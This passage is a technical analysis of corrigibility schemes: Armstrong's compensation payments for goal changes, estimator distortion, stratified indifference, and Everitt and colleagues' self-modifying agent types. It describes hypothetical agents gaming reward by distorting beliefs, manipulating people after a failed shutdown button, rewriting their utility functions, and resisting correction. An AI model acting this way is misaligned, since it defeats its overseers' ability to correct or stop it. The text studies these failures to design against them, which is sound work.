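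An agent that kept the 50/50 estimator accepts, because the bet is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. It would have accepted under *u* too, so the bet adds the same amount to both terms of C, and C stays at 0. The agent's total rises from 0.5 to 0.75. An agent certain of heads declines the bet and still has a total of 1.5, so distorting the estimator remains the better choice.

Let *B* be the value of all the bets that the agent would miss by distorting its estimator, judged by the estimator it has now. Keeping the estimator is worth 0.5 + B and distorting it is worth 1.5, so distortion pays as long as

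B < 1.

Four bets like this one would make the agent indifferent, and a fifth would make it keep its estimator. Harmful bets that the distorted agent would accept also count towards *B*. For example, an agent certain of heads would pay 0.90 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, losing 0.40 on average if the coin is fair.

This rule compares only two estimators. If the agent can choose from a wider range, a milder distortion may increase its reward even when *B* is well above 1. An estimator that gives heads a probability of 0.74 still gives tails 0.26, so the agent accepts every bet at a price of 0.25. It keeps all its winnings and also receives a payment of 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48.

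| New probability of heads | C | Total with no bets | With one bet | With five bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 1.23 | 2.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With five bets, complete certainty is the worst choice in the table, but the mild distortion beats honesty by 0.48.

Small errors in an agent's probability needn't reduce its winnings from bets at a fixed price, but any error reduces its average winnings in the number-naming game, which pays most when the agent names its exact probability. An agent whose probability is off by *e* loses e² on average in each game. Suppose it plays ten of these games on the same coin, again with winnings that count equally under both goals. The error then loses it 10e² on average and adds 2e to C. The agent does best at e = 0.1, where it gains 0.2 and loses 0.1, so it would raise its probability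 of heads from 0.5 to 0.6. With a hundred games, the best error would shrink to 0.01. More games would never shrink it to zero, because the extra payment grows in proportion to the error while the loss grows with its square, so the payment always exceeds the loss when the error is small enough.

### Compensation in the AIXI model

Armstrong's 2016 work on AIXI contains an even simpler case, with three turns. On turn 1 the agent either keeps its estimator ρ₁ or replaces it with ρ₂. On turn 2 it receives an observation that changes its reward function from r₁ to r₂. On turn 3 it receives a final observation, which its actions cannot affect. Under ρ₁, this observation is certain to earn 1 by the old reward function and 0 by the new one. Under ρ₂ it earns 0 by both. (Armstrong's text prints r₁ twice for ρ₂, but his result requires the second to be r₂.)

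Leaving out discounting, as Armstrong does, the compensation is as follows:

| Estimator held on turn 2 | Expected under r₁ | Expected under r₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ρ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent keeps ρ₁ because this earns it an extra reward of 1. Its actions don't affect its ordinary rewards, so those are the same either way.

The example doesn't specify which estimator is accurate, and the payment doesn't depend on it. The incentive happens to protect a good estimator if ρ₁ is accurate, but if ρ₂ is accurate, the agent is paid for losing a reward it would never have received. An agent that started with ρ₂ would expect ρ₁ to overestimate the old goal, and would switch to ρ₁ for that reason.

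### Which estimator judges the switch

The coin example uses the current estimator to evaluate every option. But Armstrong's 2016 value function, read literally, uses the new estimator to evaluate everything that happens after the switch, and uses the current one only to forecast the result.

This makes an overconfident estimator look valuable even when there is no compensation. In the guessing game, suppose ρ₂ always assigns probability 1 to the side it names but is right only 20% of the time, and ρ₁ correctly estimates that rate. An agent using ρ₂ would be certain of guessing correctly, so it would calculate a value of 1 on turn 2. The agent can predict this value using ρ₁. The literal formula therefore values switching at 1 and keeping ρ₁ at 0.5, so the agent switches. If the agent also uses ρ₁ to evaluate the guesses, switching is worth only 0.2.

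| Chance that ρ₂ is right | Value of switching if ρ₂ judges | Value of switching if ρ₁ judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two readings agree in Armstrong's own version of the game, because his ρ₂ is always right.

Armstrong's three-turn example is inconsistent with the literal formula. He states that the ordinary value, measured by r₁, is 1 whether or not the agent switches, because an estimator can affect ordinary rewards only through actions, and the actions here affect nothing. But if ρ₂ were used to evaluate what follows a switch, the value of switching would be 0, since the expected reward from r₁ is 0 under ρ₂. His figure of 1 is correct only if ρ₁ is used to evaluate both options. Armstrong doesn't discuss the discrepancy, and nothing in his argument suggests that he wanted the new estimator to be used to evaluate itself.

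One way to write the reading that his example needs is to separate the two jobs. Let ρ be the estimator that judges, which stays fixed throughout the calculation, and let σ be the one that the agent will be using at each point, which *g* updates after every action:

V(π, h, ρ, σ) = Eρ( Σₐ π(a | h, σ) Σₒ μ(o | h, a) [ r(o) + γ V(π, hao, ρ, g(a, σ)) ] ).

At the moment of decision, σ and ρ are the same. Replacing σ affects what the agent does later, but the agent still uses ρ to evaluate the results. It therefore values an overconfident σ only for the actions it leads to, not for its confidence.

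Compensation, however, makes the reward depend on σ again. When the goal changes, the agent receives r(o) plus a payment computed by σ, and ρ correctly counts that payment as income. This happens in the coin example, where the total of 1.5 comes entirely from judging with the sceptical 50/50 estimator. The estimator certain of heads would expect 0 from *v* and 1 from C, a total of 1. This equals its estimate of *u*, so an agent that has already switched to this estimator is indifferent to the change of goal, as Armstrong expected. Before the switch, an agent that judges correctly still has a reason to distort its estimator, and Armstrong proposed a second payment, D, to remove that reason.

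## Armstrong's repair: a second payment that cancels the profit from distortion

The second payment, D, must make distortion unprofitable while still letting the agent gain from a better predictor. Two simpler versions of D fail, but understanding them makes Armstrong's formula easier to follow.

### Two simpler payments that fail

The designers could treat a change of estimator like a change of goal. Whenever the agent switches, they would give it a reward equal to the total it expects from keeping its estimator minus the total it expects from switching. In the coin toss without side bets, an agent that becomes certain of heads would receive 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which removes its profit. But in the guessing game, an agent that adopts the perfect predictor would receive 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. It would expect 0.5 whether it adopted the predictor or kept guessing at random, so it would have no reason to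 prefer the predictor. This is the full compensation that Armstrong rejected in *Double indifference is better indifference*.

His earlier post, *Double Corrigibility*, compensates the agent only for the effect of the switch on C. If ρ is the current estimator and ρ′ the new one, the payment is

Eρ(C | ρ→ρ) − Eρ(C | ρ→ρ′),

where ρ→ρ means that the agent keeps its estimator. The guessing game has no change of goal, so C is zero and the agent keeps its whole gain from the predictor. In the coin toss the payment is 0 − 1 = −1, as it should be.

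The trouble starts when an estimator serves one goal better than the other. Suppose the warehouse robot still expects to score 8 on deliveries if its goal stays the same and 3 on saving battery if it changes, so that C is 5. A new estimator forecasts battery drain very well but is slightly worse at forecasting blocked aisles. With it, the robot would score 7 on deliveries or 9 on saving battery. (These figures are illustrative, and both estimators agree on them.) C would then be 7 − 9 = −2, and the payment for switching would be 5 − (−2) = 7. The robot would expect

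9 − 2 + 7 = 14

if its goal were about to change, but only 8 if it weren't. It would therefore try to bring the change about, which is exactly what C was meant to prevent. Armstrong declared this version obsolete when he published the next one.

### The three parts of D

The final version also pays the agent at the moment it switches, but it compares two ways of computing the same future payments:

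D = Eρ(C as ρ would compute it) − Eρ(C as the agent will actually compute it) − Eρ(later D).

All three expectations use the current estimator, ρ. The first term adds the compensation that ρ would compute at future changes of goal. The second subtracts the compensation that the agent expects to receive at the same moments, after the same events, as computed by whichever estimator it has by then. The third subtracts any D that the agent expects to collect from switching estimators again.

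If the agent becomes certain of heads, its new estimator will make C equal to 1. The 50/50 estimator would have made C equal to 0, and the agent won't switch again, so D is 0 − 1 − 0 = −1. The agent loses 1 unit of reward when it switches and regains it when its goal changes.

To see what D does in general, add up all the compensation that follows a switch. The agent receives D, then the actual C, then any later D. The last two cancel against the terms that D subtracts, and only the C that ρ would have computed is left. This equals ρ's estimate of *u* had the change of goal failed, minus its estimate of *v* given the change. Adding the agent's expected reward from *v* cancels the second estimate:

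Eρ(v) + Eρ(u) − Eρ(v) = Eρ(u).

The agent therefore uses its current estimator to judge how well a new one would serve the old goal if the change of goal failed, and values the new estimator on that basis.

The warehouse robot would therefore value the battery-forecasting estimator at 7 and keep its own, which is worth 8. It would make the same choice if its goal were not going to change, so it has no reason to cause a change. The designers might wish the robot had taken the better battery forecasts, since they are about to ask it to save battery. If the estimator is still available after the change, the robot will adopt it, because C will then be a constant and switching will raise its score from 3 to 9.

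In Armstrong's three-turn AIXI example, the agent receives a C of 1 if it keeps ρ₁ and 0 if it switches to ρ₂. With the second payment, switching brings a D of 1, because ρ₁ would have computed a C of 1. The total compensation is 1 either way, so it no longer gives the agent a reason to keep ρ₁.

D removes only the profit that the agent can foresee. *Double Corrigibility* acknowledges the same limit in its own payment, which makes the agent give up any advantage "that it can figure out using its current ρ". The agent could still profit from a distortion in a way it didn't foresee, but it wouldn't have switched estimators to get that profit. D also doesn't correct an estimator that was bad to begin with. If the robot's first estimator is wrong about the aisles, D compares every alternative with those wrong estimates.

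### Five estimators compared

Armstrong's *Example of double indifference* tests D on the coin toss with a side bet on tails. The table below keeps the earlier illustrative stakes, in which the bet costs 0.25, pays 1 on tails, and counts equally under both goals. The agent currently gives each side a probability of 0.5, and its goal is certain to change from *u*, which rewards heads, to *v*, which rewards tails. "Payoff" is the total the agent expects from *v* and the bet, using its current estimator.

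| Estimator after the choice | Payoff | Expected C | Total without D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the 50/50 estimator | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Perfect predictor | 0.875 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Random certainty | 0.625 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Certain of heads | 0.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails-leaning | 0.85 | −0.2 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

An agent that keeps the 50/50 estimator accepts the bet and an agent certain of heads declines it, which gives the totals of 0.75 and 1.5 worked out earlier.

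With a perfect predictor, the agent bets only when the coin will land tails. It then wins 0.75 half the time, which adds 0.375 to the 0.5 from *v*. C is +1 when the prediction is heads and −1 when it is tails, so its average is zero.

The "random certainty" estimator picks a side at random, without regard to the coin, and assigns it a probability of 1. The agent accepts the bet half the time. By its current estimator's probabilities, each bet it accepts is worth 0.25, so the bets add only 0.125 on average. C is again +1 or −1 with equal probability.

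The tails-leaning estimator is also always certain. It predicts tails whenever the coin will land tails, but also on one fifth of the occasions when it will land heads. It therefore predicts tails with a probability of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and heads with a probability of 0.4. The agent wins 0.75 on the half of occasions when tails comes up and loses 0.25 on the tenth when the prediction is wrong, so the bets add

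0.5 × 0.75 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.35.

C averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

The 50/50 estimator would compute a C of 0 in every row, because it gives both sides of the coin the same probability and the bet adds the same amount to *u* and *v*. D is therefore the expected C with its sign reversed, and each total with D equals the payoff.

Without D, the agent's best choice is to become certain of heads, even though this gives it the lowest payoff in the table. It would also reject the tails-leaning estimator, despite losing fewer bets with it, because the total of 0.65 is below the 0.75 it gets from doing nothing. D corrects both mistakes by subtracting 1 if the agent becomes certain of heads and adding 0.2 if it adopts the tails-leaning estimator.

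Armstrong's own example of a better but biased estimator errs towards heads. Suppose it predicts heads every time heads will come up and one fifth of the time when tails will. Its payoff is 0.8 and its expected C is +0.2. Without D its total would be 1, so the agent would choose it over the perfect predictor. With D its total is 0.8, below the perfect predictor's 0.875.

D also removes the incentive for the smaller distortions that remained when the agent had many bets to lose. With five side bets, raising the probability of heads to 0.74 earned the agent an extra 0.48, all from C, and D removes that amount. In the ten number-naming games, an error of *e* lost the agent 10*e*² and earned it 2*e* in compensation. D cancels the 2*e*, so the agent now does best with an error of zero.

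In the five-bet case, however, the agent is indifferent between the 50/50 estimator and one that gives 0.74, because both lead to the same bets. Armstrong noticed the same indifference in the coin toss without a side bet, where keeping the estimator and becoming certain of heads are both worth 0.5. An agent will protect its estimator only where its later decisions depend on it.

### Why D must subtract later D

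With only the terms for C, the agent could gain reward by temporarily adopting a worse estimator. Suppose it starts with the tails-leaning estimator, which has not yet made a prediction about the coin, and has time to switch twice before its goal changes. It first switches to the 50/50 estimator. Going back is worth 0.85 and staying is worth 0.75 by the 50/50 estimator's probabilities, so the agent goes back. It receives 0.2 for switching back, as in the table.

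The agent loses nothing by leaving the tails-leaning estimator, because the two terms for C are equal. It has that estimator when it leaves and will be using it again when its goal changes. It makes the same bets and receives the same C as if it had never switched, but ends up 0.2 better off. With time for ten round trips, it would gain 2.

The last term of D removes this profit. Before the agent leaves the tails-leaning estimator, it can foresee the 0.2 it will receive when it returns, so leaving gives a D of −0.2. The round trip earns nothing, however many times the agent repeats it.

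A commenter wondered whether there might also be a "triple corrigibility" issue, with each repair creating a new payment for the agent to manipulate. The last term is meant to stop that sequence by making D compensate for later D payments as well as for C. D is defined in terms of itself, but each D depends only on later payments, so the definition isn't circular. If the number of switches is limited, the designers can calculate the last D first and work backwards.

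The commenter was worried about estimators that can't predict exactly what other estimators will output. Armstrong replied that he wasn't assuming they could, and that everything would be much simpler if they could. His coin example does assume this, though he admits the simplification is illegitimate in general.

### When the first payment is enough

In some cases D is always zero. Armstrong calls a series of estimators *sequentially unbiased* if each earlier one expects every later one to give, on average, the estimate it gives itself. For an earlier estimator *i*, a later estimator *j* and any quantity X,

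Eᵢ(Eⱼ(X)) = Eᵢ(X).

The proof that D vanishes starts with the simplest case, in which the agent switches once from ρ₁ to ρ₂ and its goal then changes once. There is no later D, so

D = E₁[E₁(u) − E₁(v)] − E₁[E₂(u) − E₂(v)].

Here E₁(u) is the estimate of *u* if the change of goal fails, and E₁(v) is the estimate of *v* if it succeeds. Because the estimators are sequentially unbiased, E₁(E₂(u)) equals E₁(u), and E₁(E₂(v)) equals E₁(v). The two halves of the formula are therefore equal, so D is zero.

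Suppose the agent had an earlier chance to switch. The later D is zero, so the same argument applies to the earlier D, and so on back to the start. With several changes of goal, D is the sum of the terms for each change, all of which are zero. If the sums converge, C alone is enough to keep the agent from distorting its estimator.

The proof needs slightly more than the definition provides, because both terms of C are conditional expectations. The estimate of *u* if the change fails is the expected value of *u* counted only in the cases where the change fails, divided by the probability of failure. Suppose ρ₁ and ρ₂ both put the first figure at 0.1, but ρ₁ puts the probability of failure at 0.2, while ρ₂ will put it at either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal chances. Both of ρ₂'s figures are unbiased, because on average they equal ρ₁'s. But the estimate of *u* under ρ₂ will be either 1 or 1/3, which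 averages 2/3, while the estimate under ρ₁ is 1/2. The problem disappears if all the estimators give the same probability of failure, for instance because the designers fixed it in advance and the agent can't affect it.

An estimator can also be bad without changing the average C. "Random certainty" gives heads a probability of 1 in half of cases and 0 in the other half, so it is unbiased about the coin, and its D is zero. Yet it lowers the agent's payoff from 0.75 to 0.625. The tails-leaning estimator is biased, and it raises the payoff to 0.85. C gives the agent a reason to care about bias, but the agent's decisions can improve or worsen without any bias.

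Taken literally, "any quantity X" rules out random certainty after all. Let X be 1 if the estimator predicts heads *and* the coin lands heads, and 0 otherwise. The current estimator gives this a probability of 0.25. The random estimator gives it a probability of 1 whenever it predicts heads, so its average estimate is 0.5. For an estimator to pass the test for every X of this kind, the current estimator must expect heads 70% of the time when the new one gives heads a probability of 0.7, and similarly for every other probability. This is Skyrms's condition for extending Good's theorem, so an agent using the current estimator never expects to lose by adopting one that meets it.

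Alignment Research Center's *Research update* proposes a related standard for *heuristic estimators*, the principle of unpredictable errors, under which an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The principle was partly inspired by the fact that an ideal Bayesian reasoner's estimate of its future estimate equals its present one. The tails-leaning estimator violates the analogous condition for two estimators, because the current estimator can predict which way the tails-leaning one will err.

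*The best value indifference method so far* applies much the same test to the actions of an agent that is learning what its reward function should be. An action is unbiased if the agent's current beliefs equal its expected beliefs after the action. Any difference is the action's bias, which the method uses as a correction so that the agent is suitably indifferent to actions that would bias what it learns.

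### Whether the payments stay finite

Since D refers to later D, an agent that can keep switching forever might have to add up payments that grow without limit. Armstrong's AIXI version gives some bounds. Every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the size of C, the difference between two values, can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). If the goal can change on every turn, the discounted sum of all the C payments is at most

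1/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9, a single C can be as large as 10 and the sum can reach 100.

The bound on D is harder to get because each D subtracts all the later ones. Write S for the largest possible sum of C payments and M for the largest possible size of any D. The two terms for C contribute at most 2S. A later D that arrives *k* turns from now counts for γ to the power *k*, and the sum γ + γ² + γ³ + … equals γ/(1 − γ). Therefore

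M ≤ 2S + M × γ/(1 − γ).

If γ is below 0.5, the multiplier γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so each round of later payments adds less than the one before. With γ = 0.4, the multiplier is 2/3 and S is about 2.8, so M is at most about 16.7. The multiplier reaches 1 at γ = 0.5, where the inequality no longer limits M, and rises to 9 at γ = 0.9.

This condition excludes most agents that anyone would worry about. An agent with γ below 0.5 values one reward on the present turn more than the same reward on every later turn combined, so it would hardly plan ahead.

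D might still stay finite for more patient agents, since the bound is based on the worst case at every step. If all the estimators are sequentially unbiased, D is zero at any discount rate. The payments are also finite if the goals are bounded and both the goal and the estimator can change only a limited number of times. Armstrong said general convergence results would be harder and left a full discussion for another post.

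*Double Corrigibility* gives a further reason to expect the C payments, at least, to stay small. If the agent's estimates don't change between changes of goal, the estimates for the intermediate goals cancel in the total. Suppose the robot expects 8 from deliveries, 3 from saving battery and 6 from tidying shelves, and the designers give it these goals in that order. It receives 8 − 3 = 5 and then 3 − 6 = −3. The total of 2 is the difference between its estimates for the first and last goals, and adding more goals in between wouldn't change it.

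Armstrong didn't prove convergence, and he also didn't work out what happens to the agent's incentives if the forecasts used in D are slightly wrong. These are the current estimator's forecasts of how much each possible successor would receive for switching again. *Indifference*, a later formalism that Henrik Åslund helped develop, extends compensation to several agents, each indifferent to changes in its own reward function and in the others'.

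### Choosing when the goal changes

D stops the agent from profiting by changing how it computes C. But the agent might instead try to control the cases in which its goal changes, as one commenter on *Double indifference is better indifference* objected.

The first attempt concerned a formula that gives each of two goals a fixed weight of one half and scores each goal only in the cases where it applies. An agent receives enough material for 1 to 10 objects and can press a button that changes its goal from making paperclips to making staples. It presses the button only if it receives enough for 10. The staple cases are then worth 10 and the paperclip cases 5 on average, so the formula gives 7.5, compared with an average of 5.5 without this strategy. Armstrong replied that with compensatory rewards, the agent computes C after it knows how much material it has, so pressing the button leaves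 its total unchanged for every amount.

The commenter then took the case of the helper that presses the button whenever it receives enough for 5 or fewer paperclips, and hid the amount from the agent. Armstrong blamed the apparent gain on his own sloppy definitions. Once he clarified what it means for the change to fail, the agent's total fell from 8 back to 5.5.

The commenter accepted this and worked out what it implied. If the agent only builds the helper and then goes to sleep, it behaves like an agent that maximises paperclips and believes that the change of goal will fail. *Indifference utility functions* sets out the corrected definition in full. The AI's utility is *u* unless somebody presses the button and the change goes through, in which case it is v + C, with

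C = E(u | pressed, change failed) − E(v | pressed, change succeeded).

This settles the objection about probability, but the agent still plans for a world where the change fails. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this "effective disbelief". *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, posted later in May 2016, describes how it could be dangerous. If people press a shutdown button and nothing happens, they will try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. The AI cares about exactly those cases, so it would prefer a plan that keeps people from interfering after the button fails, perhaps through psychological manipulation. The designers could promise not to react, but the post calls this brittle and unrealistic.

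D does not address this problem. It makes the agent judge a new estimator by how well it would serve *u* if the change of goal failed, so the agent would be attracted to an estimator that was unusually good at predicting how people react to a broken button.

### Stratified indifference

In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Armstrong (2017) tried to avoid comparing success with failure. He wanted the AI to be indifferent between worlds where people choose *u* and worlds where they choose *v*, and not to plan for people panicking over a one-in-a-billion failure.

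In his example, an AI has a lottery ticket that wins with probability 0.1. People will later choose between *u* and *v*, with equal chances if the AI does nothing. If the ticket wins, the AI can use the money to raise whichever goal people chose to 1. Otherwise *u* stays at 0 and *v* at 0.5. The AI could arrange for people to choose *u* only when the ticket wins. The value of *u*, given that people choose it, would then be 1. A scheme that compensates the AI up to that value whenever people choose *v* would give it an expected utility of 1, as though it were sure to win the lottery.

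*Stratified indifference* instead asks which goal people would have chosen if the AI had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. It keeps scoring each case by that goal even if the AI's interference leads people to choose the other one. Under the default action, the cases where people choose *u* are worth 0.1 on average. The cases where they choose *v* are worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The AI expects

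0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.325.

If the AI rigs the choice, it loses in the cases where people would have chosen *v* and the ticket wins. People now choose *u*, the AI spends the money on *u*, and *v* stays at 0.5. The AI's expected utility falls to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it does not rig the choice.

The method has a weakness as a means of control. It gives the AI an incentive to learn what people would have chosen if it had taken the default action, but no particular incentive to preserve the mechanism by which they choose. One commenter pointed out that people might never shut down an AI that does nothing, so an AI that judges by what they would have done in that case may ignore a real shutdown signal. Armstrong confirmed that this matched his model.

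Stratified indifference makes no payment when the goal changes, so there is no C for a distorted estimator to inflate. But the agent isn't *reflectively stable*, meaning it would have reason to change its own design if it could. Armstrong noted that compensatory payments could make it stable. Those payments would depend on the agent's own estimates, so the agent would again have a reason to distort those estimates.

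## The alternative: plan by the present goal and pay no compensation

With Armstrong's payments, the agent still maximises the total reward it actually expects, and the payments adjust that total so that a change of goal doesn't affect it. Designers can get much the same behaviour without payments by having the agent score every plan by its current goal, even for turns on which it will have a different goal. None of its reward then depends on its estimates, so it can't gain reward by distorting them.

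### Two ways to value the future

Armstrong's 2016 work on AIXI defines one value function that uses the present goal throughout, V, and another that follows the changes, W. Here *f* again gives the next reward function:

V(π, h, r) = Σₐ π(a | h) Σₒ ξ(o | h, a) [ r(o) + γ V(π, hao, r) ]

W(π, h, r) = Σₐ π(a | h) Σₒ ξ(o | h, a) [ r(o) + γ W(π, hao, f(r, o)) ]

V and W differ only in the last term, which is *r* in V and f(r, o) in W. W is the average reward the agent will actually receive if it follows π.

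Suppose the warehouse robot expects to score 8 on deliveries if its goal stays the same and 3 on saving battery if the manager changes it. Under W, a plan that leads to the manager's message is worth 3 and a plan that avoids it is worth 8, so the robot would give up as much as 5 to avoid the manager. If it expected 12 from saving battery, it would seek out the manager. Under V, the robot scores both plans by deliveries and assumes it will keep making them after the message. Both plans are worth 8, so it has no reason to seek or avoid the message. Armstrong concluded that a safely corrigible agent must choose its policy by V.

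### Adding a change of estimator

Armstrong saw no problem in letting an agent that uses V also change its estimator. In the formula with a fixed judge ρ and a changing estimator σ, the goal *r* stays fixed too. Changing the estimator then matters only because it affects which actions the agent takes.

The goal does not change in the guessing game, so V gives the same values as before and the agent still switches to the perfect predictor.

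In the coin toss, a goal that rewards tails will soon replace one that rewards heads. Under V, the agent values heads at 1 throughout, even after the change. Becoming certain of heads doesn't make heads more likely according to the current estimator, so the agent gains nothing from the distortion and loses the value of the side bet on tails.

Each estimator has the same total as with C and D together, because V directly computes what the old goal would be worth if the change failed. V also avoids Armstrong's difficulty with infinite sums. He could bound D only for γ below 0.5, but V is at most 1/(1 − γ) for any discount rate γ, because each reward is at most 1.

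### Planning on a false assumption

The disadvantage of V is that the agent plans as though it will keep a goal it is about to lose. Suppose the robot can either complete 6 deliveries before noon, or spend the morning moving parcels to a staging area and complete 10 deliveries in the afternoon, but the manager will tell it at noon to save battery. The second plan scores higher under V, so the robot spends the morning staging parcels, switches to saving battery at noon, and delivers nothing.

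A compensated agent would choose the same plan, but it would receive compensation for the 10 deliveries it didn't make, so its forecast of its own total would be correct. V's forecast is wrong, which is why Armstrong called this approach "inconsistent corrigibility". He also required an estimator to predict the agent's own later actions. The robot's estimator may therefore correctly predict that the robot will sit still all afternoon, while under V the robot must plan as if it will be delivering parcels.

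Designers who write the planning procedure can build in the false assumption. The assumption is harder to maintain in an agent that learns the value of its actions from experience. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such an agent might accidentally learn how changes of goal affect its behaviour. They suggest that the risk depends on the learning algorithm. SARSA estimates an action's value using the action the agent actually takes next, so it may pick up the effects of a goal change. Q-learning is off-policy and uses the best next action available, so it may naturally ignore those effects.

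Everitt and Hutter also distinguish *weak* corrigibility, in which an agent has no incentive to prevent a change to its goal, from *strong* corrigibility, in which it also has an incentive to keep the means of correction working and to avoid hard-to-reverse changes that its user might later object to. Agents that plan by V are weakly corrigible but may not be strongly corrigible. In one example, an agent rewarded for diamonds can start a diamond-making process that nobody will be able to stop. The agent predicts that the user wants only a million diamonds and will change the agent's goal once that many have been made. It starts the process anyway, because every diamond earns reward under its present goal.

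Hudson gets a similar effect without a false forecast. His agents can reject any update without penalty. They choose each action by its predicted value under the original goal *if they were to reject updates*, but they don't actually reject them. Because the agents could reject updates, the prediction can be accurate even though they never do.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

In Armstrong's model, the agent's goal changes in response to an observation. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues let the agent make the change itself. One part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the agent's policy or goal for the next turn. The agent can stay unchanged by selecting its current one. They assume that the agent can make almost any such change at any time. This overestimates what real systems can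 do, but they wanted to find agents that would refrain from harmful changes even with this much freedom.

They compare three ways to value an action. Here *u* is the present goal and π is the present policy, *u*′ and π′ are the goal and policy that the action installs, and *h*′ is the history after the next observation.

| Agent | Value of an action | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
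| Hedonistic | E[ u′(h′) + γ V(π, h′) ], with each later turn scored by the goal installed by then | Seeks it | Cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | E[ u(h′) + γ V(π, h′) ], with every later turn scored by *u* | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | E[ u(h′) + γ V(π′, h′) ], with every later turn scored by *u* | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

Everitt and colleagues measure how well each agent does by the original goal, given what the agent will actually do after modifying itself.

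Their Theorem 14 concerns the hedonistic agent. Let u′ be a goal that gives a score of 1 to everything. An agent that installs u′ on every turn has a value of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, whatever it does in the world. Suppose an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move, and it submits one that makes its utility function return 1 in every situation. From then on, the agent has no reason to win at chess and only needs to make sure nobody restores the old function.

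The ignorant agent judges by its present goal but doesn't consider that a new policy would act differently. In Theorem 15, Everitt and colleagues show that replacing the successor such an agent's policy installs with another one doesn't change the policy's value, provided that the policies and goals don't depend on past modifications. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer a competent successor to one that would wreck its own circuitry.

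The realistic agent also judges by its present goal, but it correctly predicts that the new policy will choose its later actions. By Theorem 16, if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original goal, in every situation the agent reaches. The proof goes one turn at a time. Suppose the chess agent considers a successor that plays as well as it does, except after one reply that has a probability of 0.01. After that reply, the successor loses a game that the agent would have had a 60% chance of winning. Installing the successor lowers the expected score by 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, before discounting. Any loss makes installing the successor worse than keeping the current policy, so an agent that has acted optimally up to that point will not install it. The proof depends on the agent giving every observation a positive probability,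 which the model requires.

Bill Hibbard had earlier shown that an optimal policy without self-modification exists. Everitt and colleagues point out that such a policy also exists for ignorant agents, which may still choose a harmful modification because it has the same value to them as leaving themselves unchanged. Theorem 16 rules this out for realistic agents by covering every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. A realistic agent may still make harmless changes, such as adopting code that runs faster but acts the same. The chess agent could also alter the program that reports the state of the board, because the theorem covers changes to the agent but not to its observations.

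The guarantee requires perfect optimisation. Tětek and colleagues found that slightly bad choices can build up through self-modification, and they trace the problem to discounting. On turn 1, even a large loss far in the future counts for little, so the agent may install a successor that will cause one. Designers who really care less about later turns could accept this, but those who added the discount factor γ only to make planning easier care about later losses as much as early ones.

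Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist designers who try to correct a badly specified goal. If its designers want it to learn its goal over time, it may modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also remove any instruction to explore, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility. An agent that explores too little may end up with a wrong model of the world.

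In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) apply the realistic agent's test to training. Their system treats each new piece of experience as a possible modification of itself. It forecasts how training would go with and without that experience, and scores both forecasts with a frozen copy of its current estimator of future reward. It accepts the experience only if training on it wouldn't lower the score. Opryshko and colleagues report less reward hacking (collecting reward without doing the intended task) in a range of environments, while performance on the intended task kept improving. But the frozen copy comes from a learned reward model and value function, so the system could still accept harmful experience that these score too highly.

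### Extending the three types to estimators

Armstrong's V treats a change of goal as what Everitt and colleagues call an ignorant agent would, since it scores everything by the present goal and assumes that the present policy will continue. W is close to what they call hedonistic. But they let only policies and goals change. The agent's belief, their term for its probability estimator, stays fixed, and they assume that its predictions don't depend on past self-modifications.

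Theorem 16 seems to cover estimators too, but applying it to them seems to contradict the guessing game, where switching estimators doubles the agent's expected reward. If an estimator affects only the agent's actions, replacing it amounts to adopting the policy that the new estimator would produce. The theorem then implies that a realistic agent never adopts an estimator that would make it act worse, as judged by its current estimator. It also implies that the agent can never gain from a switch, because its first policy was already optimal.

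The difference is what the agent knows about itself. Everitt and colleagues value each policy as though the agent knew which action the policy would choose after any history. If an agent knew that ρ₂ would name heads but still gave heads a probability of 0.5, it would expect only 0.5 from switching. In Armstrong's example, an agent using ρ₁ doesn't know which side ρ₂ will name, and the whole gain comes from this logical uncertainty.

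The three types can still be extended to estimators, though Everitt and colleagues don't do this. A hedonistic agent would judge the future by the estimator it is about to adopt. An ignorant one would judge by its current estimator and assume that the same estimator will go on choosing its actions. A realistic one would also judge by its current estimator, but would predict that the new one will choose the actions. In the guessing game, where keeping ρ₁ is worth 0.5, suppose that ρ₂ is always certain of the side it names and that ρ₁ knows how often ρ₂ is right. Leaving out discounting, the agents would value a switch as follows:

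| Agent | Estimator that judges | Estimator expected to guess | ρ₂ right 20% of the time | ρ₂ always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | ρ₂ | ρ₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Ignorant | ρ₁ | ρ₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Realistic | ρ₁ | ρ₂ | 0.2 | 1 |

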